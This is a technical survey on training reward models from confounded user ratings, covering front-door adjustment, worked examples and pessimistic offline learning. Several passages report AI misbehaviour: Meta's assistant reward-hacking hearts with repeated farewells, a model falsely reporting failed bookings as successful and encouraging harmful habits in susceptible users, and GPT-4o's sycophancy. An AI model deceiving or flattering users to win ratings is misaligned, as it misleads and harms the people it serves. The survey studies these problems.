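# Front-door adjustment and pessimism for reward models trained on confounded user feedback

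## Reward models, logged ratings and hidden user intent

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI assistant's responses by how well people are likely to receive them. Developers train it on human feedback, which has mostly come from paid annotators, and then use its scores to train the assistant. Once an assistant is deployed, feedback can also come from its deployment log, which records prompts, responses and user reactions such as a thumbs-up. Logged reactions cost the provider almost nothing, and they come from the people who use the product.

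The log is observational, so a user's intent may have affected both the assistant's response and the user's rating. The log records that intent only in part. A reward model trained on such data can therefore attribute approval to the response that was due to the kind of user who received it.

Front-door adjustment, a method from causal inference, can under some conditions estimate the effect of a cause on an outcome despite a hidden common cause, by using an observed step between the two. Pessimistic policy learning handles uncertain estimates by choosing the action with the highest lower bound on its value rather than the highest estimate. Whether the two methods together can recover the true effect of a response on its rating depends first on how developers train reward models and what logged ratings contain.

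### Training a reward model

The standard recipe starts from pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, gives each response a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and makes the choice depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

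A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Developers let a neural network play the part of r, usually a language model with its output layer changed to give a single number. They adjust the network to minimise the loss

−Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over all the pairs, y⁺ is the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that lost. Only differences in reward mean anything here. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out, adding any function of the prompt to r leaves every probability as it was. This has a useful side: a rater who is generous to everything is generous to both responses, and the generosity cancels.

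Logs seldom hold pairs. A user sees one response and reacts or, far more often, does nothing. The usual substitute is a classifier that predicts a single reaction. If s is 1 when the reaction occurs and 0 when it does not, and p is the probability that the network assigns to it, the loss for one example is

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

which is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. Nothing cancels any more. If users with one purpose react warmly to whatever they get, the classifier can lower its loss by detecting the purpose.

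Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy is lost by training on single responses instead of pairs. They took a public set of annotator comparisons, kept one response at random from each pair, labelled it a winner or a loser, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier was only about 3% less accurate at ranking responses than a model trained on the pairs. This result is encouraging for the formula but is weak evidence about how it would perform on logged ratings. Each label still recorded a win or a loss against another response to the same prompt, so a user's general tendency to rate generously could not affect it.

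Developers then use the scores in reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the assistant writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Over many updates, the assistant shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of response that were rare in the log, so a small error in the scores can cause a large change in behaviour.

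### Companies that learn from logged reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a small language model to predict which Meta AI chatbot responses would get a heart. Users add this "Love" reaction by pressing and holding a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. The team trained the model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and raised the share with a heart to 10%. On later conversations, the model scored a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time.

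The scores also predicted the results of live tests in which Meta replaced one version of the assistant with another. Across ten versions, the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. This is the best evidence in the paper for learning from logs. These tests divide users at random, so the new version caused the change in hearts, not a difference between audiences. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to raise the score.

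Han and colleagues trained an assistant against three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and love, and varied the weight on love. In a randomised live test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a heavier one raised it by 28%, from 1,000 to roughly 1,280 per million responses. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the heavier one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the heavier weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages were merely unclear.

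Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical of this approach in *CharacterFlywheel*, a later paper on Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found that models predicting whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but still judged them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. The models also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had sounded in earlier turns. Meta instead used these signals to help rank candidate responses for the next round of training.

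*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns user behaviour into reward signals for its Composer model and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The training also led Composer to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Meta's use of hearts had led its assistant to ask fewer questions. Neither company had meant to change how often its assistant asked questions.

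Users' follow-up messages can also show how satisfied they are. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) treats each user's next message in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with language models, as feedback on the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, about 82% expressed no verdict, 17% were negative and 1% positive. A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The researchers recovered some extra positives from the ambiguous middle level, discarded the rest of that level and kept 186,000 examples. Their reward model learns the order of the four remaining levels without pairwise comparisons. It estimates the probability that satisfaction exceeds each level, and its score is the sum of these probabilities plus 1.

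The larger of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, while the best of the eight conventional models compared scored 62.8%. RM-Bench tests whether reward models score responses on substance rather than style. On RewardBench, an older and more general test, the larger model scored 86.0%, against 95.1% for the best rival. The log therefore contains usable information about quality, but these results don't establish what else it contains.

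### Medical experts and their questions

A confounder is a common cause of an action and its outcome, and it makes their association differ from the action's causal effect on the outcome. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example from preference learning. Some users are medical experts, who ask about niche topics and so receive complex responses full of jargon. Experts are also more inclined to like such responses. Expertise therefore affects both the response and how the user judges it, but the data do not show who is an expert.

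Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead.

| | Medical experts (half of users) | Other users (half of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive a technical response | 80% | 20% |
| Thumbs-up rate for a technical response | 80% | 20% |
| Thumbs-up rate for a plain response | 60% | 60% |

Four in five of the technical responses in this log went to experts, so their overall thumbs-up rate is 68%, compared with 60% for plain responses. A developer who compares the two rates would conclude that technical writing raises approval by 8 points. But if the assistant wrote technically for everyone, the rate would be the average of 80% and 20%, which is 50%. Technical writing therefore lowers approval by 10 points, and training on the raw comparison would wrongly favor it.

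A real reward model also sees the prompt, which reveals a good deal about the user, but the findings of Nie and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in practice. The ratio of positive to negative reactions in their data differed so much between tasks, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could do well by recognising the task and ignoring the quality of the response. The goodbyes from Meta's assistant may have a similar origin. In the training data for the "Love" model, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. A contented user who is about to leave prompts a farewell from the assistant and, for the same reason, gives a heart. Han and colleagues call the outcome reward hacking, meaning that the assistant learned to exploit a flaw in the score. Confounding by intent is a plausible explanation for the flaw, although the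 live test cannot separate the goodbyes from the warmer tone that accompanied them.

### Causal vocabulary

Below, X is the prompt and logged context, U is the hidden intent, R is the rating, and A is the response or some property of it, such as technical style.

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No chain of arrows may lead back to its start. According to *Causal Diagrams* (2017), a variable is a cause of every variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows forwards. For the assistant, the graph has arrows from X to A, from A to R, and from U to both X and R. It may also have an arrow from U to A, if intent affects the response other than through the prompt.

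The expression do(A=a) means setting the response to a by intervention, whatever the user's intent. Observing that the response was a differs because it also gives information about who was asking. In the table, the thumbs-up rate is 68% given an observed technical response and 50% under do(A=technical).

A back-door path is a route between A and R that begins with an arrow pointing into A. One such path runs from the response back to the prompt, then back to expertise, and then forward to the rating. A back-door path makes A and R vary together even if A has no effect on R.

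Back-door adjustment removes this by comparing cases that are alike in some observed variables Z which block every back-door path, and then averaging over how common each value of Z is:

P(R | do(A=a)) = Σ P(R | A=a, Z=z) P(Z=z), summed over the values z

If the log recorded expertise, the formula would correctly give 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% for technical responses. If the log does not record expertise, the prompt can replace it in the formula, provided that intent affects the response only through the prompt.

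Overlap means that every combination the formula needs occurs in the data with positive probability. If no ordinary user had ever received a technical response, we could not learn from the log how ordinary users rate technical responses. The exact same wording almost never appears twice, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe responses by underlying features, such as tone or length, and require overlap only for those features.

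A mediator M is a variable through which the action affects the outcome. Here, the response changes M, and M changes the rating. For example, M might be whether the user copies the answer into a document. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator when no observed Z blocks the back-door paths.

### What a correct estimate would measure

The target is E[R | do(A=a), X=x], the average rating that users who send prompt x would give if the assistant answered with a. Identifying this quantity means showing that, under stated assumptions, it can be computed from the distribution of the logged data. Ratings are incomplete as well as confounded. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a logged reaction as requiring both that the user liked the response and that the user bothered to react.

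Even a perfect estimate of the target measures a response's effect on ratings, not its effect on the user. In real data, Peng and colleagues noticed that users tend to complain when the assistant rightly refuses a request. Their pipeline corrected 572 such complaints in the whole collection. Without this correction, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, down from 90.4%. The refusals caused these complaints, so causal adjustment would have kept them.

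In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Simulated users disliked hearing about the error, and within a few rounds of training the assistant was falsely reporting successful bookings. When the researchers filtered such conversations out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of the trip. In a therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users would reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. The lies and the encouragement caused higher ratings, so a reward model with better causal inference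 would still have rewarded them.

The study had no real users, as the paper states. Evidence from deployment came within a year, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes several changes together caused this behavior, including the new signal, which weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. The company's live tests had looked good because the users who tried the update liked it.

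*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Conversations with a marked potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The share was also high where the user had visibly adopted a false belief, but it was well below average where the user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret in the transcript. The study had no ratings of alternative responses by the same users, so differences in who has such conversations may confound the comparison. It also found that a standard Anthropic preference model, which scores responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, neither favoured nor discouraged responses with this potential much on 360 synthetic prompts. Raw user ratings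 seem to favour such responses more than a reward model of that kind does.

A developer who still wants to estimate the effect on ratings, perhaps as one signal among several, has three options. The first is to find a mediator in the log, use front-door adjustment to deal with the hidden intent, and use pessimism to limit the harm from errors in the estimate. The second is to adjust for what the log records, on the grounds that the prompt and its context already contain everything through which intent affects the response. The third is to randomise. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small experiment that overrides users' choice of model can remove bias that a large log alone cannot.

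## The case for front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment can estimate an action's effect on the rating without a record of intent. It splits the effect into two links, one from the action to a mediator and one from the mediator to the rating. The analyst estimates each link separately and combines the estimates. Under the right conditions, this avoids the distortion that hidden intent causes in a direct comparison of actions.

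### Pearl's three conditions

The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proved that a mediator M identifies the effect of an action A on an outcome R if three conditions hold:

1. M carries the whole effect of A. Every chain of arrows from A to R passes through M.
2. Nothing confounds A and M. No open back-door path connects them.
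3. A blocks all confounding of M and R. Every back-door path between M and R closes once the analyst holds A fixed.

The simplest graph that meets all three has arrows from U to A, from A to M, from M to R, and from U to R. The assumptions are that no arrow runs directly from A to R and none runs from U to M.

Pearl illustrated front-door adjustment with smoking. Suppose an unobserved genotype causes both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Smokers would then get cancer more often even if smoking were harmless. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the genotype affects tar only by making people smoke, we can work out the effect of smoking from measurements of smoking, tar and cancer, without measuring the genotype.

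The formula also needs overlap, meaning that each value of M occurs with each value of A. Some smokers must have little tar and some non-smokers must have a lot. If smoking completely determined the amount of tar, the data could not separate the effect of tar from the effect of being the kind of person who smokes.

### Deriving the formula

Take the link from the action to the mediator first. Since nothing confounds A and M (condition 2), the observed association between them is the effect:

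P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a)

In the four-arrow graph, the only other route between A and M goes from A back to U, forward to R, and back to M. U and M both cause R, but a shared effect does not make its causes vary together. The route therefore creates no association between A and M unless the analyst selects cases by their ratings.

The link from the mediator to the rating takes more work, because a back-door path runs from M back to A, back to U and forward to R. People with one value of M tend to have chosen a different action from people with another, and so tend to differ in intent. But A blocks this path (condition 3), so the analyst can use back-door adjustment with A as the adjusting variable:

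P(r | do(m)) = Σ P(a′) P(r | a′, m), summed over the values a′

The weights are P(a′), not P(a′ | m), because changing the mediator by force would not change what people had already chosen.

Condition 1 allows the two links to be joined. If A affects R only through M, setting A to a can change the rating only by changing how often each value of M occurs. (Condition 3 helps here too. Once A is set, nothing links M and R except the effect of M itself.) The result is the front-door formula:

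P(r | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(a′) P(r | a′, m)

Every term on the right is an ordinary probability that does not involve U, so an analyst can estimate it from a log of A, M and R.

In the formula, a is the action that an intervention imposes, and a′ is the action that a person would have chosen unprompted. *Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (Bartels, 2026) bases an alternative derivation on this distinction. The derivation imposes a on everyone, then sorts people by what they would have chosen. The share who would have chosen a′ is still P(a′), and the mediator follows the imposed action, so its probabilities are P(m | a). Among people with the same a′ and the same m, the imposed action makes no further difference to the rating, so the analyst can take their ratings from logged cases in which people chose a′ and got m. This derivation doesn't require an intervention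 on the mediator, which helps when it is unclear what such an intervention would mean. It also explains why the formula works. People's own choices carry information about their intent, and averaging over a′ restores the population's normal mix.

*Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (Freni, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) writes the standard derivation of the front-door formula as seven small rewrites, five of which apply rules from Pearl's calculus of interventions. It also provides a test that finds every set of variables for which the formula is correct in a given graph. The algebra is therefore not in dispute, but any such test assumes the graph is correct. Pearl said the basic limitation of his methods is that observational studies usually cannot test the assumptions in the graph.

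### Conditioning on the prompt

Across a whole log, the conditions would almost certainly fail because the prompt is a confounder. Suppose mathematics questions often get answers with a worked example and often get a thumbs-up, while requests for poems get neither. The prompt then confounds the mediator and the rating. If users also choose a particular mode for mathematics, the prompt confounds the action and the mediator as well.

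The remedy is to apply the formula separately to cases with the same prompt and logged context X:

P(r | do(a), x) = Σ_m P(m | a, x) Σ_a′ P(a′ | x) P(r | a′, m, x)

The three conditions now have to hold only among cases that share a value of X. Averaging the results over P(x) gives the effect for all users. X should contain only things settled before the action, such as the prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation, because anything the action changed could carry part of the effect.

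Conditioning on X makes the assumptions more believable but leaves less data for each estimate, since each combination of action and mediator must occur for each value of X. In practice, an analyst has to group similar prompts or fit a statistical model across them.

### A numerical example

Many users send an assistant the same prompt, asking it to explain compound interest. They can choose a "detailed" mode or leave the assistant in its standard mode. Here A is the mode (1 for detailed), M is whether the answer contains a worked example, and R is whether the user gives a thumbs-up. The hidden intent U is 1 for users engaged in deep study and 0 for those who want a quick look-up. The numbers are invented:

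- Half of the users are studying, so P(U=1) = 0.5.
- Of those who are studying, 80% choose the detailed mode. Of the others, 20% do.
- The answer contains a worked example 70% of the time in detailed mode and 30% of the time in standard mode.
- The probability of a thumbs-up is 0.3 − 0.1M + 0.5U. A worked example lowers it by 10 points for everyone, perhaps because it makes the answer longer, and users who are studying are 50 points more generous.

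Half of all users choose the detailed mode, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Of those who do, 80% are studying, against 20% of those who don't. The overall thumbs-up rates in the log are therefore:

Detailed: 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.63

Standard: 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.37

The detailed mode seems to raise approval by 26 points. But if the company imposed one mode on everyone, half of the users would be studying in either case:

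Detailed for all: 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.48

Standard for all: 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.52

The true effect is −0.04, so the mode slightly lowers approval. The company can't do this second calculation, because it uses U. All the company can see is this:

| Mode chosen | Worked example | Share of conversations | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | Yes | 35% | 60% |
| Detailed | No | 15% | 70% |
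| Standard | Yes | 15% | 30% |
| Standard | No | 35% | 40% |

The front-door formula needs nothing else. The table gives the probability of a worked example in each mode as P(M=1 | A=1) = 35/50 = 0.7 and P(M=1 | A=0) = 15/50 = 0.3.

For the link from worked example to rating, the company averages over the two modes, each of which half of the users chose:

With a worked example: 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45

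Without one: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55

Joining the links gives:

P(R=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.48

P(R=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.52

These are exactly the true values. The effect can also be calculated more quickly, because the detailed mode makes a worked example 40 percentage points more likely and a worked example lowers approval by 10 percentage points, which gives 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.04.

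Comparing the modes only among answers of the same kind would be a mistake. The detailed mode leads by 60% to 30% among answers with a worked example, and by 70% to 40% among those without one. Both gaps are 30 points, which is further from the true effect than the raw gap of 26. Statisticians have long warned against adjusting for variables that the treatment affects, partly for this reason. Pearl pointed out that the front-door formula does use such a variable, but in two stages instead of one.

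The example is also relevant to reward models, which score responses rather than modes. Without data on the chosen mode, the thumbs-up rate is 51% for answers with a worked example, since (0.35 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.30) / 0.5 = 0.51, and 49% for answers without one. A reward model trained on these data would learn to favour worked examples slightly, but the middle step of the front-door calculation shows that they lower approval by 10 points. For training an assistant, this estimate may be more useful than the estimated effect of the mode.

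### The same calculation as two regressions

With real data, analysts often estimate the two links by linear regression. Bellemare and Bloem (2020), in *The Paper of How*, set out the method for economists in two equations:

M = κ + γA + error

R = λ + δM + φA + error

The coefficient γ measures how much the action changes the mediator, and δ measures how much the mediator changes the outcome when the action is held fixed. The estimated effect is the product γδ. In the compound-interest example, γ is 0.4 and δ is −0.1.

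The remaining coefficient, φ, is the difference between actions that persists when the mediator is the same, 0.30 in the example. With ordinary least squares, the raw difference always equals γδ + φ, here −0.04 + 0.30 = 0.26. Front-door adjustment counts the part that runs through the mediator as the effect and attributes the remainder to confounding. That attribution depends on the assumption that M carries the whole effect, because the data alone cannot show that the remainder is confounding.

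Bellemare and Bloem tested front-door adjustment on 100,000 simulated cases that met all its conditions. The true effect was 0.250. The front-door estimate was 0.254, while a regression that ignored the hidden confounder gave 0.454, almost twice the true effect. A regression that included the confounder, possible only because the data were simulated, gave 0.252. These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold, as the proof implies, but the assumptions may be false in real applications.

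### Shared rides and tips

The most convincing application so far comes from ride-hailing, which, like AI assistants, produces large logs. Uber and Lyft passengers can book a solo ride or authorise the company to match them with another passenger for a lower fare. Drivers commonly believe that sharing lowers tips. But frugal passengers may be more likely both to authorise sharing and to tip little, and the logs do not record frugality.

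*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024), a later version of the same work, studies 95.67 million rides taken in Chicago in 2019. The action is authorising a shared ride, the mediator is whether the passenger ends up sharing, and the outcome is whether the passenger tips. About 30% of those who authorised sharing rode alone, because the company's algorithm found no suitable match.

Passengers who booked solo rides tipped 20.4% of the time, and those who authorised sharing tipped 8.7% of the time. Among those who authorised sharing, 8.6% tipped if they shared and 9.2% if they rode alone. This small difference suggests that most of the gap between solo and sharing bookings comes from which passengers choose the cheaper option rather than from sharing itself.

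Matching is not purely random, however. When a baseball game ends, many people want rides in the same direction, which makes matches more likely. Traffic also gets worse, which may affect tips. The researchers therefore compared rides with the same origin, destination and two-hour time slot, and also controlled for the fare, in both regressions. This is the version of the formula that conditions on X. The 5,929 pairs of areas and 4,380 time slots gave about 26 million possible groups, many of them empty even in a dataset of this size.

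With these controls, the ordinary regression estimated that authorising a shared ride lowered the chance of a tip by 6.28 percentage points. Authorising raised the chance of sharing by 67.7 points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points, so the front-door estimate was a reduction of 0.78 points. If the method's assumptions hold, the remaining 5.50 points were due to selection. For the size of the tip, the ordinary regression estimated a reduction of 5.5%, and the front-door method estimated 0.57%.

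Nobody can share a ride without authorising it, so one of the four combinations of action and mediator never occurs and the full formula cannot be used. A simpler version still gives the effect on people who took the action:

effect = P(M=1 | A=1) × [P(R=1 | A=1, M=1) − P(R=1 | A=1, M=0)]

It compares only people who took the action, with and without the mediator, and does not use the ratings or tips of anyone else.

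The study's strength is that an algorithm, not the passenger, decided who shared a ride, but its assumptions are open to question. If choosing the cheap option makes people feel less obliged to tip even when they ride alone, the method counts that effect as selection. The study also had no experiment to check its estimate against, and the size of its dataset makes the estimate precise but not necessarily correct.

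### Job training and an experimental check

Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, compared a front-door estimate of the effect of job training with an estimate from a randomised experiment. Both estimates came from a study of a US programme under the Job Training Partnership Act. The action was signing up for the programme, the mediator was showing up for the training, and the outcome was earnings over 18 months. Of the adult men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled.

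As with shared rides, nobody could have the mediator without the action. Glynn and Kashin took the difference in average earnings between men who showed up and men who signed up but stayed away, and multiplied it by the share who showed up, which gave an effect of $1,375. This comparison is more doubtful than the ride-sharing one because the men decided whether to attend. Those who did were probably more diligent and would have earned more anyway, so Glynn and Kashin expected the estimate to be too high.

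The estimate was somewhat high but fell within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. Difference-in-differences was then used to try to remove the influence of diligence by subtracting the earnings gap that the two groups already had before the training. This lowered the estimate to $1,345, slightly closer to the experimental result.

Falling inside a confidence interval is only modest evidence, because the interval can include quite different values. The comparison with ordinary adjustment is stronger evidence. For men who were or had been married, Glynn and Kashin compared participants with eligible men who had not signed up, adjusting for different sets of recorded characteristics. Adjusting for age, race and training site gave estimates that were too low, and adding past earnings made them too high. The front-door estimates used no data on men who had not signed up, yet they were closer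 to the experimental result with every set of characteristics and changed little from one set to another. Glynn and Kashin argue more generally in a companion paper, *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), that the front-door method can be a useful alternative even when its assumptions do not hold exactly.

Their other application went less well. They estimated how much the availability of early in-person voting in Florida had raised turnout in 2008 among people who had voted early in 2006. The mediator was voting early in 2008. They rejected the plain front-door estimates as implausibly large. People who vote early in one election are habitual voters and would often have turned out anyway, while the comparison group included people who did not vote at all. They got small positive effects that they were willing to defend only after subtracting the same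 estimate for other groups of voters, whom early voting should not have affected much.

### Why convincing applications are rare

Pearl published the method in 1995, but Bellemare and colleagues, writing in 2024, knew of only two earlier published applications in social science. Both were by Glynn and Kashin, who acknowledged that the conditions did not strictly hold in either. Statisticians who commented on Pearl's original paper, including David Cox, Nanny Wermuth, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin, had already questioned whether the assumptions would often be realistic.

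Even the smoking example is open to challenge. Bellemare and colleagues note that smoking may cause cancer other than through tar, in which case tar does not carry the whole effect. A hazardous workplace may cause both tar deposits and cancer, in which case controlling for smoking does not remove all the confounding between them.

The conditions are hard to meet together. The action's entire effect on the outcome has to pass through the mediator. The mediator also has to vary for reasons other than the action, or there is no overlap, and those reasons must be unrelated to the hidden confounder. But people who choose an action usually have some control over what happens next. The motives that lead someone to sign up for a course, for example, also affect whether they attend it.

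Front-door adjustment is promising when something other than the person's own motives comes between choice and outcome. Bellemare and colleagues list several examples. A criminal record may affect employment through a background check, which is sometimes wrong. A medical condition may affect treatment through a screening test that gives false positives and false negatives. A user may choose to open an app or start a session, an algorithm then decides which feature or promotion to show, and the company observes how much the user spends or how long they stay. They add that this works best with inside knowledge of what goes into the algorithm.

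### What the method offers for assistant logs

A deployed assistant fits this last description well. The user chooses a mode, the system produces an answer, and the user rates it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt in the same mode may get a worked example one time and not another. This random variation could serve the same purpose as the matching algorithm did for shared rides. The company also knows exactly what text and settings the model received, while the researchers in Chicago knew less about the matching. If intent can influence the answer only through the prompt and the mode, which are both logged, nothing hidden confounds the mediator.

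The strongest argument for front-door adjustment in this setting is that it does not require measuring intent. Users seldom say why they are asking, and a request to explain compound interest looks the same from a student before an exam and from someone filling in a form. Asking everyone about their purpose would annoy them and produce unreliable answers. With back-door adjustment, a purpose that nobody thought of can bias the result, whereas the front-door formula does not require a list of possible purposes. U had two values in the example, but the calculation would be the same if it represented a hundred purposes combined with expertise, mood and a general habit of giving high ratings.

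The company instead has to measure a property of the assistant's answer. The log contains every answer in full, and a classifier can label whether each of millions of answers contains worked examples, at little cost. The method therefore relies on text the company already has instead of information about users' minds, which the log almost entirely lacks.

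## The case for combining front-door adjustment with pessimism

Front-door adjustment deals with hidden intent, but the analyst still has to estimate its probabilities from the log. A deployed assistant may give some kinds of response millions of times and others only a handful. Estimates for the rare kinds are noisy, so a developer who picks the action with the highest estimate will often pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Pessimism addresses this problem, and a method called PESCAL combines it with front-door adjustment.

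### Why the highest estimate is often a lucky one

*Pessimistic Causal Reinforcement Learning with Mediators for Confounded Offline Data* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-armed bandit, which is a repeated choice among three options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward. In the example, arm 1 has the highest average reward and arm 3 the lowest, and the log contains few trials of arm 2. The estimates for arms 1 and 3 are therefore close to the truth, while the estimate for arm 2 can easily be higher than both.

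The risk is moderate with one rare arm but grows quickly with more. Suppose one style of answer appears 10,000 times in a log and gets a thumbs-up 65% of the time. Another style appears 10 times and has a true approval rate of 50%. The rare style will have the higher observed rate if at least 7 of its 10 users approve, which has a 17% chance of happening. With twenty such rare styles, the chance that at least one has a higher observed rate than the common style is 98%.

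Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. It arises because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. Each estimate may be right on average, but the estimate for the chosen action is too high on average, because an action is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high. If all actions were equally good, the chosen action's apparent advantage would come entirely from estimation error.

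### The pessimism principle

The remedy is to subtract a margin of error Γ(a) from each action's estimated value and choose the action with the highest result. With a margin of 1.96 standard errors, as in the usual 95% interval, the common style has a lower bound of about 64%. A rare style with 7 approvals out of 10 has a lower bound of about 42%, so it is no longer chosen.

If every true value lies within its margin, a short argument shows how much the pessimistic choice can lose. Let v(a) be the true value of an action, v̂(a) its estimate, a* the best action and â the action with the highest lower bound. Then:

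v(â) ≥ v̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ v̂(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ v(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first and last steps hold because the margins are correct, and the middle step holds because â has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best action. This bound does not depend on the margins of the other actions, so the log can contain almost no data on bad actions as long as it covers the best one well.

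Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins the best policy would encounter. They also show that, for one standard class of problems, no method can do much better with the same data. Their penalty is the exploration bonus of online reinforcement learning with its sign reversed. An online learner adds a bonus to uncertain actions because it can try them and learn from the results, which a learner with only a log cannot do. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) treats caution about rarely tried actions as a central principle of learning from deployment data. It also mentions keeping the new policy close to the logging policy as an alternative to lower bounds.

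One of the guarantee's two requirements is that the margins hold for all actions at once, which separate 95% intervals do not ensure. In the example, a rare style with 9 or 10 approvals out of 10 still beats the common style after the penalty. Among twenty rare styles, the chance that at least one does so is about 19%, much lower than 98% but not negligible.

The other requirement, which Jin and colleagues call compliance, is that rewards in the log follow the same distribution, given the state and the action, as the rewards the new policy will receive. The logging policy may choose actions in any way that uses only recorded information. Hidden intent violates compliance. In the earlier example of medical experts, the thumbs-up rate for technical responses was 68% in the log, but the true rate was 50%. With a million cases, the margin around 68% would be tiny, and pessimism would not correct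 the error. The adjustment for confounding therefore has to come before pessimism.

### Earlier methods with mediators

Wang, Yang and Wang (2020) had already brought front-door adjustment into reinforcement learning in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*. Their algorithm, DOVI+, is for a learner that can experiment but also has a large confounded log, such as medical records in which doctors may have prescribed partly because of findings they didn't write down. DOVI+ applies front-door adjustment to each action's effect on the next state, and the adjusted log reduces the trial and error needed. The bound on the learner's total loss contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the log becomes more informative.

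DOVI+ is optimistic, so it suits a developer who can run experiments rather than one who has only logged data. The paper gives proofs but no empirical tests. It assumes the reward at each step depends only on the recorded state and action, and that the hidden variable affects only the next state. A thumbs-up that depends on the user's intent would therefore have to count as part of the next state.

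Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022) used only logged data in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*. A Markov decision process is a model of repeated decisions in which each action brings a reward and affects the state in which the next decision is made. Theirs adds a hidden confounder and an observed mediator at every step. If Pearl's three conditions hold among cases in the same state, and the mediator carries the action's whole effect on both the reward and the next state, then applying the front-door formula to the log at each step gives the value of any policy that uses only the recorded state.

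In a simulated example, an estimator that assumed no hidden confounding stayed biased however much data it received. The bias of the mediator-based estimator shrank towards zero, even when one of the two sets of models it relies on was wrong. But the method only estimates the value of a given policy, with a confidence interval. It does not search for the best policy, which is the step that favours policies whose values are overestimated by chance.

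The model also assumes that confounding is memoryless: the hidden variable at each step depends on the past only through the current recorded state. This is doubtful for an assistant, because a user's purpose usually lasts a whole conversation. The assumption could still hold if the earlier turns reveal whatever part of that purpose carries over. Wang and colleagues note that a weaker version, which allows the hidden variable to depend on a limited stretch of the past, would also suffice.

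### PESCAL for a single decision

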